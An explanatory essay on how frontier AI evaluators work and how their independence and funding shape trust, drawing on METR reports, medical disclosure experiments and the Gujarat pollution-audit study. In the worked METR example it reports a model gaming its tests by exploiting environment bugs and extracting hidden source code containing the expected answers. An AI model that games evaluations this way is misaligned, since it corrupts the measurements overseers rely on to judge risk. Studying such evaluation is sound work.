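# Designing AI evaluators that technical skeptics would trust

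## What do AI evaluators do, and who are they?

An AI evaluator is an organization that tests AI models, or examines the companies that build them, and reports the results. Most of this work concerns "frontier" models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable available. A small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them. These developers test their own models before release and publish the results in a long document called a system card. Third-party evaluators, which are separate from the developer, test some of the same models, usually at the developer's invitation.

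Developers have policies that tie precautions to test results. For instance, a company promises stronger safeguards before it releases a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Regulators have also begun to ask for outside scrutiny. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives two examples: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. It therefore matters a good deal whether the results are trustworthy, and that depends partly on what kind of check was done.

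### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, verification and auditing. An evaluation measures or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a developer says it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organization meets a standard. The paper's definition of a frontier AI audit also requires deep and secure access to non-public information.

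Suppose a developer says that its model cannot run a research project unaided and that its staff monitor the model's internal use. An evaluator can test the first claim by giving the model research tasks. The results won't show whether the second claim is true, so verifying it means examining the monitoring system and its logs. An auditor would do both, then assess whether the company's practices as a whole meet a stated standard.

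The terms "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" do not have settled meanings. *Audit Cards* (2025) applies "audit" to formal evaluations in general. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reserves "evaluation" for a single test and uses "assessment" for a broader judgment based on tests, documents and interviews. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they strictly defined it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted one outside review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

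Two recent projects by METR, a nonprofit that specializes in testing what AI systems can do autonomously, show how much these activities can differ. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days and said the work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed about six weeks later, examined the whole company and drew on internal information. METR's access was therefore much closer to what an auditor would have. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can check less of the reasoning.

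### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is a useful worked example because METR disclosed the awkward details. Every step involved a choice that could have skewed the result.

The evaluator begins by choosing a risk. METR (2026) asked whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, since AI that improves AI might advance faster than people can control. It focused more on capability (what the model can do) than on alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend), because it judged capability to be the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. That judgment is reasonable, but an evaluator who picked only risks on which a model is weak could write a reassuring report in which every sentence is true. As a partial remedy, members of an international network of government testing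 institutes agree that evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run the tests, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's difficulty in human hours. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which keeps the scoring consistent. But real work is messier, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messy tasks. The human testers also lack the background knowledge of an experienced employee, so they probably take longer than one would. Both differences make a model look more useful than it would be in an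 office.

The opposite error is also possible, because a suite of tasks can only measure capability up to the difficulty of its hardest tasks. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

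The evaluator then needs access to the model. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, evidently one without the usual restrictions. METR used both through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and received a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access of an ordinary user. Still, OpenAI decided which versions to hand over. If a developer supplies a weaker version or allows too few days, the evaluator ends up testing something other than the product that will be released. Limited testing also makes evaluators rely more on the developer's own data. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores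 on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member, and ran only a small number of tests itself. Any error in the developer's figures carries over into such an assessment.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, is probably the step outsiders see least. A model needs surrounding software, called a "scaffold" or "harness", that gives it tools, returns the results of its actions and helps it keep track of a long job. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes spurious failures before moving to a separate, larger test set. Performance also depends on how many tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, the model is allowed to use. OpenAI cites a hacking exercise in which UK AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. A low score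 can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the test gave it too few resources. Developers benefit from weak elicitation when they want to show that a model is safe, and from strong elicitation when they want to advertise what it can do.

Scoring a model can require judgment even when it follows a fixed procedure. METR runs a model six independent times on each task, around a thousand runs in all, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how many hours the task takes a human. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "time horizon". GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR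 detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The standard rule is defensible, but it gives a zero to a model that cheats on a task it might have solved honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and an evaluator who wanted a particular answer could have published only one of them.

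After scoring, somebody compares the result with a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, and METR concluded that the model fell short of it. The time horizon could not support that conclusion, so METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Developers write these thresholds themselves, and often word them so that no score can determine whether a model has crossed them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached "CB-1", meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached "CB-2", the ability to stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of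 the following version's card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision on biology but said the company should make clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without such a number, the developer can decide where the threshold lies after seeing the result.

The last step is writing the report. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR wrote that there was an informal understanding that these staff would look only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions in response to their review. It added that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. Such a right can bias what evaluators publish even if the developer never uses it,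 because evaluators know about it while writing.

### The kinds of evaluator

Developers' own teams do most of the testing. They know the model best and have access that no outsider gets, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

METR, the best-known nonprofit evaluator, accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers supply it with access and tokens. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is scheming against the people who run it. Commercial testers sell their services or build tests for clients and partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such product, Scale's DualChem, which is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

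Academic researchers mostly study models after release, with the same access as the public. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) places evaluators on a spectrum of independence, with contractors as "second parties" and outside researchers as third parties. It also warns that developers' terms of service can deter outside researchers by forbidding reverse engineering or automated data collection.

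Some governments have their own institutes, including Britain's AISI and the American CAISSI, which is in the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives CAISSI's full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Both institutes have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

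Nearly all outside work on unreleased models depends on an invitation from the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that evaluations typically happen when a company opts in or commissions and pays for them, and that the company controls the terms either way. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of METR's own model evaluations, and twelve were partnerships with the developer. The other three were done without company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download.

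The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the body that ran it and to that body's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. Other bodies ran the remaining 166 or so, an average of just over two per card.

The study found few outside evaluators, and the same ones recurred across developers. Some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders also repeatedly supported these evaluators, and the concentration was significantly greater than random allocation would produce. If this is right, a reader who sees outside testing in ten system cards should not count it as ten independent opinions. Shared funding does not prove shared bias, and a small field with scarce expertise would show some repetition however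 it was organized.

The study's main limit is that it could only map what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention third-party evaluators only in general terms, and sometimes do not name them even when the developer has used them. The study misses any outside test that a company left off its card, so the true share of outside work could be higher than 32%. Counting evaluations also doesn't measure effort, since a quick benchmark run and two weeks of expert testing are one entry each.

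### What developers want outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, assigns outside testers three functions in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 4, 2025).

One is confirmation, in which the outsider checks work the developer has already done. This can mean rerunning the developer's tests, reviewing whether the tests measure what they should, or following the whole argument from evidence to safety conclusion. The Forum acknowledges that rerunning the tests requires a near-identical version of the model and a full record of prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to obtain. It also acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch mistakes made while running the tests, and that a review of the safety argument covers only the design on paper, which may differ from the system in operation.

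In robustness assessments, outsiders use their own methods. They may design new tests, as METR does, or attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these methods vary in quality, that qualified people are scarce, and that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when a much wider range of adversaries can try. The remaining function, supplementation, gives the developer extra help. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that the company lacks the knowledge to build, more to add to the company's capacity than to check its claims.

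The Forum presents these as its members' current practices, which vary, and not as standards. Even so, the list suggests that the developer is the customer. The developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they should look, and the Forum recommends giving them only the minimum information necessary. It says good assessments produce recommendations that inform the developer's decisions. It mentions the confidence of other "stakeholders" as a benefit of replication, but it does not cover regulatory compliance or broader auditing. An evaluator could perform all three functions well without having to tell the public whether the company had kept its commitments.

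## Why do informed skeptics doubt evaluators, and what changes their minds?

Informed skeptics doubt evaluators for different reasons. Some think evaluators exaggerate the dangers of AI, and others think evaluators make AI developers look more responsible than they are. A report that reassures one group may confirm the other's suspicions, so an evaluator needs to answer each doubt separately.

### What the skeptics object to

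Some skeptics suspect that frightening claims about AI are good advertising. Serazio argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Richard Seymour made a similar case from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He interprets AI insiders' warnings that their products could wipe out humanity as claims that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment.

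Both writers had AI companies in mind. Leicht extended the worry to evaluators in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 was new. The press and social media reward findings that a model can do something new and scary. A model that does it 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does it 50% of the time, so evaluators gain little attention by measuring how often it happens. Developers benefit too, because a finding that a model can scheme and plan supports their claim to be building something powerful. They also decide which evaluators get access and which results go into the system card.

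The argument intensified in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and suggested that the model's hacking skills made it too dangerous to release publicly. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or said how often it reported flaws that did not exist. She said that withholding the model also stopped outside experts from checking the claims, while improving the company's image. A security blogger's post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, found that only seven pages of the 244-page system card covered the central claim, and that they too gave no baseline for comparison. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* concluded that people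 should, for now, almost entirely discount what AI companies say about their own models.

The best reply to this doubt is an outside test, and AISI, the British government's institute, ran one. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, and calls the model a step up over earlier frontier models. These results are decent evidence against Newport's suggestion that Mythos might be little more than an older model tuned to a few benchmarks. They don't supply the comparison with older security tools that Khlaaf asked for. Quinn also reported, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Still, a reader who treated every warning as salesmanship would have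 missed a real change. METR used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI might someday do, and has removed it because AI systems can now do it.

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, have nearly the opposite complaint. Leading experts have warned of human extinction and cannot agree on how to make advanced AI safe, so the campaigners argue that a company should have to prove its work safe before it continues. They object that evaluation lets the company continue unless somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous, and that a steady flow of reports gives the public the impression that someone is in charge.

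Leicht wanted evaluations to succeed, but he worried that people were learning from them to do nothing. He argued that if the results show serious danger now, evaluators should be telling companies to stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, the dramatic presentation is overblown, and people will remember that when a truly alarming result arrives. He proposed that someone, not necessarily the evaluator, turn each set of results into a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations".

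Evaluators can answer that they never claimed to be gatekeepers. In an early statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it had no formal access commitments. Evaluators can also point out that a law tying releases to test results needs working tests and people who know how to run them. When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required a new model to pass specific evaluations before release. The EU's code of practice and Illinois' SB 315 now call for outside scrutiny, which makes the groundwork look more worthwhile. But a duty to hire an auditor is much weaker than a power to stop a release. Better testing does less to answer this doubt than any other, because skeptics object to what happens after the test.

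Skeptics also worry that evaluators depend on developers for access, a concern METR has largely conceded. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. They had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could drop out silently partway through, and each could redact its own non-public information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

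This candor is a point in METR's favor, although readers still cannot judge the missing claims. METR has a stronger answer to concerns about financial conflicts of interest. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's Beth Barnes, who once worked at OpenAI, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity to minimize real or perceived conflicts of interest. She also disclosed that she had signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI, though she had since come to think the clause was probably unenforceable. Selling shares and refusing donations removes a financial motive to please developers, but the evaluator still needs their permission to test the next model.

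Other critics object that evaluators belong to a closely connected circle. Leicht observed that many prominent evaluation organizations had the same funders as the policy groups that lobbied for evaluations, so the lobbyists were in effect campaigning for their sister organizations' income. People also move between developers, evaluators and government institutes, and some are old friends. Critics fear that evaluators will look for the failures that developers already worry about and miss the ones that nobody in the circle has thought of.

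METR has a fairly broad list of donors, including general foundations, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and funders closer to the AI safety community, such as Longview Philanthropy. The list also includes AISI, so one evaluator partly funds another. Evaluators' defenders reply to concerns about staff that few people understand frontier models, that most of those people learned the trade inside this circle, and that critics should judge the staff by their published work. That is a fair defense of the individuals, but it is weaker against the worry about blind spots, since a whole field can share one without anyone behaving badly.

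Finally, skeptics doubt that the tests measure much. Khlaaf's point about missing comparisons is an example, since a count of software flaws found by a model means little if older tools would have found them too. Leicht described a "rabbit-duck problem", named after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. When an evaluator reports that a model did something bad under certain conditions, worried readers notice the bad behavior, unworried readers notice that the researchers set up the conditions, and neither side changes its mind. He wanted evaluators to focus more on how likely a model is to misbehave and how much harm its help would add in practice. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, made a more basic complaint about the industry, that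 companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Good evaluators partly agree with this criticism. METR warns readers when its measurements become unreliable, and AISI said what its tests of Mythos could not settle. Such admissions make an evaluator's claims narrower and easier to defend, but may frustrate a minister who wants to know whether a model is safe.

### Trust and trustworthiness

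The aim should be for people to trust only the evaluators that are trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, called seeking more trust "a stupid aim". The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much trust.

O'Neill argues that trust is something other people give, so no institution can rebuild it alone. An institution can be trustworthy and provide usable evidence that helps others judge whether it is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill might trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, someone could trust METR to time AI agents on software tasks and have no opinion on whether it can judge biological weapon risks. At the Stanford workshop, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said that the field had no clear framework showing which evaluators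 are trustworthy and in what areas.

This is also why O'Neill gives little weight to opinion polls. When a pollster asks whether people trust scientists or politicians, the sensible answer is "To do what?" In a book chapter, O'Neill adds that information about such general attitudes can offer little or no help to someone trying to place trust well. Suppose a survey found that most people would rather have independent scientists than companies test AI. That would be useful to a politician choosing a popular policy, but it would not show that the scientists' tests were any good.

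Readers can misjudge an evaluator by believing a bad one or dismissing a good one. A publicity campaign that raised confidence in all evaluators equally would reduce the second error but increase the first. To reduce both, readers need signs that good evaluators show more often than bad ones. If nine in ten evaluators of each kind declare themselves independent, the declaration doesn't help readers tell them apart. But if nine in ten good evaluators and only three in ten bad ones would give a critic their raw data, readers who see an evaluator do so should triple their odds that it is good.

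O'Neill gives the example of the shop where she buys her socks. She trusts it because it has made itself vulnerable to her by taking socks back without asking questions. This policy costs the shop little if its socks are good, but a shop with bad socks would be reluctant to copy it because the returns would cost a great deal.

Openness does not automatically have this effect. In her Reith Lecture *Trust and Transparency*, O'Neill argued that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. Accountability can also turn into paperwork. A midwife told O'Neill that the forms took longer than delivering the baby. An evaluator could publish hundreds of pages and complete every item on a checklist without submitting any of its claims to a check they might fail.

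### How experts react to funding and disclosure

The main experiment on how experts read signs of credibility comes from medicine. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, and The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes the design. The researchers gave 269 board-certified physicians abstracts of invented trials of three made-up drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. They varied each trial's rigor (high, medium or low) and its funding: a large drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no funder mentioned. Each physician read three abstracts, which together covered every level of rigor and kind of funding.

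The physicians could tell good methods from bad. According to MDedge, they were 36% less likely to prescribe a drug after a low-rigor trial than after a medium-rigor one. But they were also 32% less likely to prescribe it if industry had paid for the trial than if the abstract named no funder, and half as inclined as when the NIH had paid. These figures appear to describe odds, in which case a 32% drop would take a physician from a 50% chance of prescribing to about 40%. Industry funding therefore reduced their willingness to prescribe almost as much as a drop from medium to low rigor did, and the reduction was about as large for high-rigor trials as for low-rigor ones.

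Kesselheim's team thought that a trial's rigor, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant" of its credibility, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012). But The Incidental Economist defends the physicians on the grounds that an abstract cannot show whether the sponsor withheld data, buried an unfavorable study or hired a ghostwriter. If these things happen more often in industry-funded work, the funder's name is evidence about the parts the reader cannot see, although nobody knows exactly how much to discount. This defense seems right, and it suggests letting readers check more of a study so that they have to infer less from who funded it.

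Two later experiments found no such effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed 354 French general practitioners one abstract each from a set of 75 real abstracts of industry-funded trials with favorable conclusions. Some versions named the funder, some also listed the trial authors' financial ties, and some mentioned neither. On a scale from 0 to 10, naming the funder changed confidence by +0.2 (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.0), and naming both the funder and the ties changed it by −0.4 (−1.3 to 0.4). The researchers designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, so it may have missed a moderate one.

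*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from 395 Dutch psychiatrists, each of whom read one version of an invented trial of an antipsychotic. On a ten-point scale, they rated the trial's credibility at an average of 4.64 when industry funding was disclosed and 4.76 when it wasn't, a difference well within chance. Yet when asked directly, the same psychiatrists gave an average of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results, a belief they did not apply to the trial they had read.

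The most likely explanation for the conflict is that experts discount for funding when something makes them think about it, and often overlook it otherwise. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), Kesselheim's physicians knew that the trials were fictional and that the study was about funding disclosure. Each of them also saw different funders side by side. The French and Dutch doctors read a single abstract and did not know what the researchers were testing.

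Disclosing a conflict can also change the behavior of the person who has it. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. Those who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not disclose it, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for the difference. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reported similar results in 2011. One possible reason is that advisers who have disclosed a bias feel free to act on it. The oncologist Aaron Mitchell suggested to MDedge that publishing drug companies' payments to doctors may have had this effect, though he was speaking about human psychology in general and had no data. The Incidental Economist also mentions studies in which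 patients trusted their doctors more after hearing about a conflict.

Skeptics in the AI debate already look for money and connections, so they are more like Kesselheim's physicians than the French and Dutch ones. An evaluator should probably expect them to discount its work heavily for any tie to a developer, however good the methods. They may also be harsher in general. In the Dutch study, psychiatrists with a PhD or an active research career rated the abstract's credibility 0.6 points lower than their colleagues did.

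Other findings apply less well to AI evaluation. Physicians can spot standard marks of rigor, such as randomization and blinding, in an abstract. AI evaluation has few equivalents, so a careful evaluator may get less credit. The Dutch psychiatrists also found the trial more credible when the new drug failed to beat an existing one (5.10 against 4.29), presumably because they know that positive results are overrepresented in the literature. Readers of AI evaluations can't use that shortcut as easily, because a determined skeptic can find a commercial motive behind a reassuring result or an alarming one. These medical studies also recorded only immediate reactions to short abstracts. They did not test what would change the mind of someone who had publicly dismissed an evaluator for years, or whether pay actually biases results, which field experiments on auditors address more directly.

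### What would answer each doubt

An unreliable evaluator can easily profess good intentions, so such statements should not persuade a skeptic. The observations below would be harder to fake. Some depend on developers or governments as well as the evaluator, especially those that address the complaint that evaluations legitimize AI development.

| Doubt | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|
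| Alarming results are marketing | The evaluator reports dull and disappointing results as prominently as frightening ones, with error rates and a comparison to existing tools. |
| Evaluations legitimize development | The evaluator says before testing which results should delay a release, and the public can see whether the developer complied. At least one release has changed as a result. |
| Evaluators depend on developers | The access agreement is public and gives the company no veto and no silent exit. The evaluator has published a damaging finding and kept its access. |
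| Evaluators share funders and a worldview | A team with different funders and different views on AI risk repeats the test and gets a similar result. |
| The tests measure little | The evaluator publishes predictions of what a model will do in real use, and they turn out to be accurate more often than simple guesses. |

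## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

The medical experiments show how readers react to a funder's name, but not whether the funder changes the result. The best evidence that funders can change results comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, on the private firms that audit polluting factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. But the reform changed several things besides who paid the auditors, which matters for anyone who wants to copy it in AI.

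### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor. The auditor's team visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and files a report with the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

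The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then around $480) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements for the lower price. Auditors could also win business by being known as lenient, and could expect a plant to hire someone else if they reported violations.

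Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions under new rules. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called "backchecks", to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

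Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulate matter in boiler smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The researchers concluded that auditors were making up readings just below the limit, presumably because these attracted less attention than very low ones. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

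The new rules reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, but they did not end false reporting. For particulate matter, 39% of auditors' readings in the reformed group still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 in the second year), and they reported more pollution under the new rules. The improvement therefore cannot simply be due to more honest firms joining the reformed scheme.

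Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This suggests that honest reports changed what plants did when the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above.

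### What the experiment can and cannot isolate

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each element separately. The random assignment therefore shows that the package worked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who pays.

The evidence about individual elements is weaker. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed group relative to the other plants. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Backchecks may also have mattered, since audit firms that had recently had a surprise check at one of their plants under the old rules reported more accurately at such plants afterward.

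The reform's elements probably depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, they could have picked lenient ones even when the money came from a central pool. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the old price, auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements. If the researchers had raised the pay without checking the work, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. An AI evaluator that refuses developers' money but changes nothing else has adopted only part of the reform.

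Parts of the reform would be hard to copy in AI. Backchecks are convincing because two teams can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and expect similar numbers. AI results are less stable, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show. In Gujarat, 34 to 42 audit firms also took part each year, while only a few organizations can test frontier models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where it takes time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would probably suit AI too.

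The kind of dishonesty may differ as well. Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have invented their data, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything like that. If money biases AI evaluators, it more likely affects their judgment calls, such as which risks to test or how hard to push a model. A repeat test with the same design would miss this bias. The experiment is strong evidence that people slant their findings when a client can replace them, but it does not measure the size of the effect among AI evaluators.

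### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued debt usually paid the agencies to rate it, and many complex securities with excellent ratings turned out to be very risky.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this arrangement affected ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency. One team rated new securities and was closer to the business side, while the other monitored ratings internally. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by issuers. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

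Neither study assigned the payment method at random, and two agencies can disagree because they use different methods. But a difference in methods would not easily explain why the gap grew with the money at stake. The case is also a reason not to rely on reputation alone to keep a small field of well-known evaluators honest. The rating industry was small and its leading agencies were well known, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that reporting does not stay reliable without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

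The reforms that followed mostly left issuers in charge of hiring. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront, presumably so they would be paid even if the issuer disliked the rating. Congress later restricted the other services agencies could sell to the companies they rated. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

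### Who can punish an unwelcome result?

Every evaluator needs money, and every funder has preferences. A useful way to compare funders is to ask which findings each would dislike and whether it could make the evaluator regret them.

| Who pays | Who can punish the evaluator | What the payer may not want to hear |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else next time | The model is dangerous or its safeguards are weak |
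| Philanthropists | Large donors, by not renewing their grants | The risk they are worried about is small |
| Government | Ministers and legislators, through the budget | A policy has failed, or a national champion is unsafe |
| A levy on the industry | Developers acting together, through the fund's rules | Anything that is costly for the whole industry |
| Insurers or business customers | The insurer or customer, by switching evaluators | Little, as long as the result is accurate about losses they would bear |

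An advantage of developer fees is that the companies creating the risk pay to have it examined. The money also grows with the amount of testing, so the public does not have to rely on charity to check some of the world's richest companies. Apollo Research defends fees in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in more established industries. It generally asks for the market rate until a better mechanism exists. It refuses work where the pay depends on the outcome, and it does not take grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

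These rules are sensible, but they don't remove the evaluator's incentive to win the next contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that even an evaluator on a flat fee may feel that future work depends on favorable findings. The Gujarat experiment supports their concern, since the researchers removed the plant's power to choose the auditor as well as to set the fee.

Philanthropists usually don't have a product being tested, and an evaluator funded by general donations can choose its own questions. But donors who fund research on catastrophic risks from AI tend to believe those risks are serious, so an evaluator that kept finding nothing alarming might struggle to raise its next grant. Skeptics who think evaluators exaggerate could reasonably find this more worrying than a fee from a developer, which gives the evaluator a reason to understate risks. Donors can also stop giving when their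 interests change.

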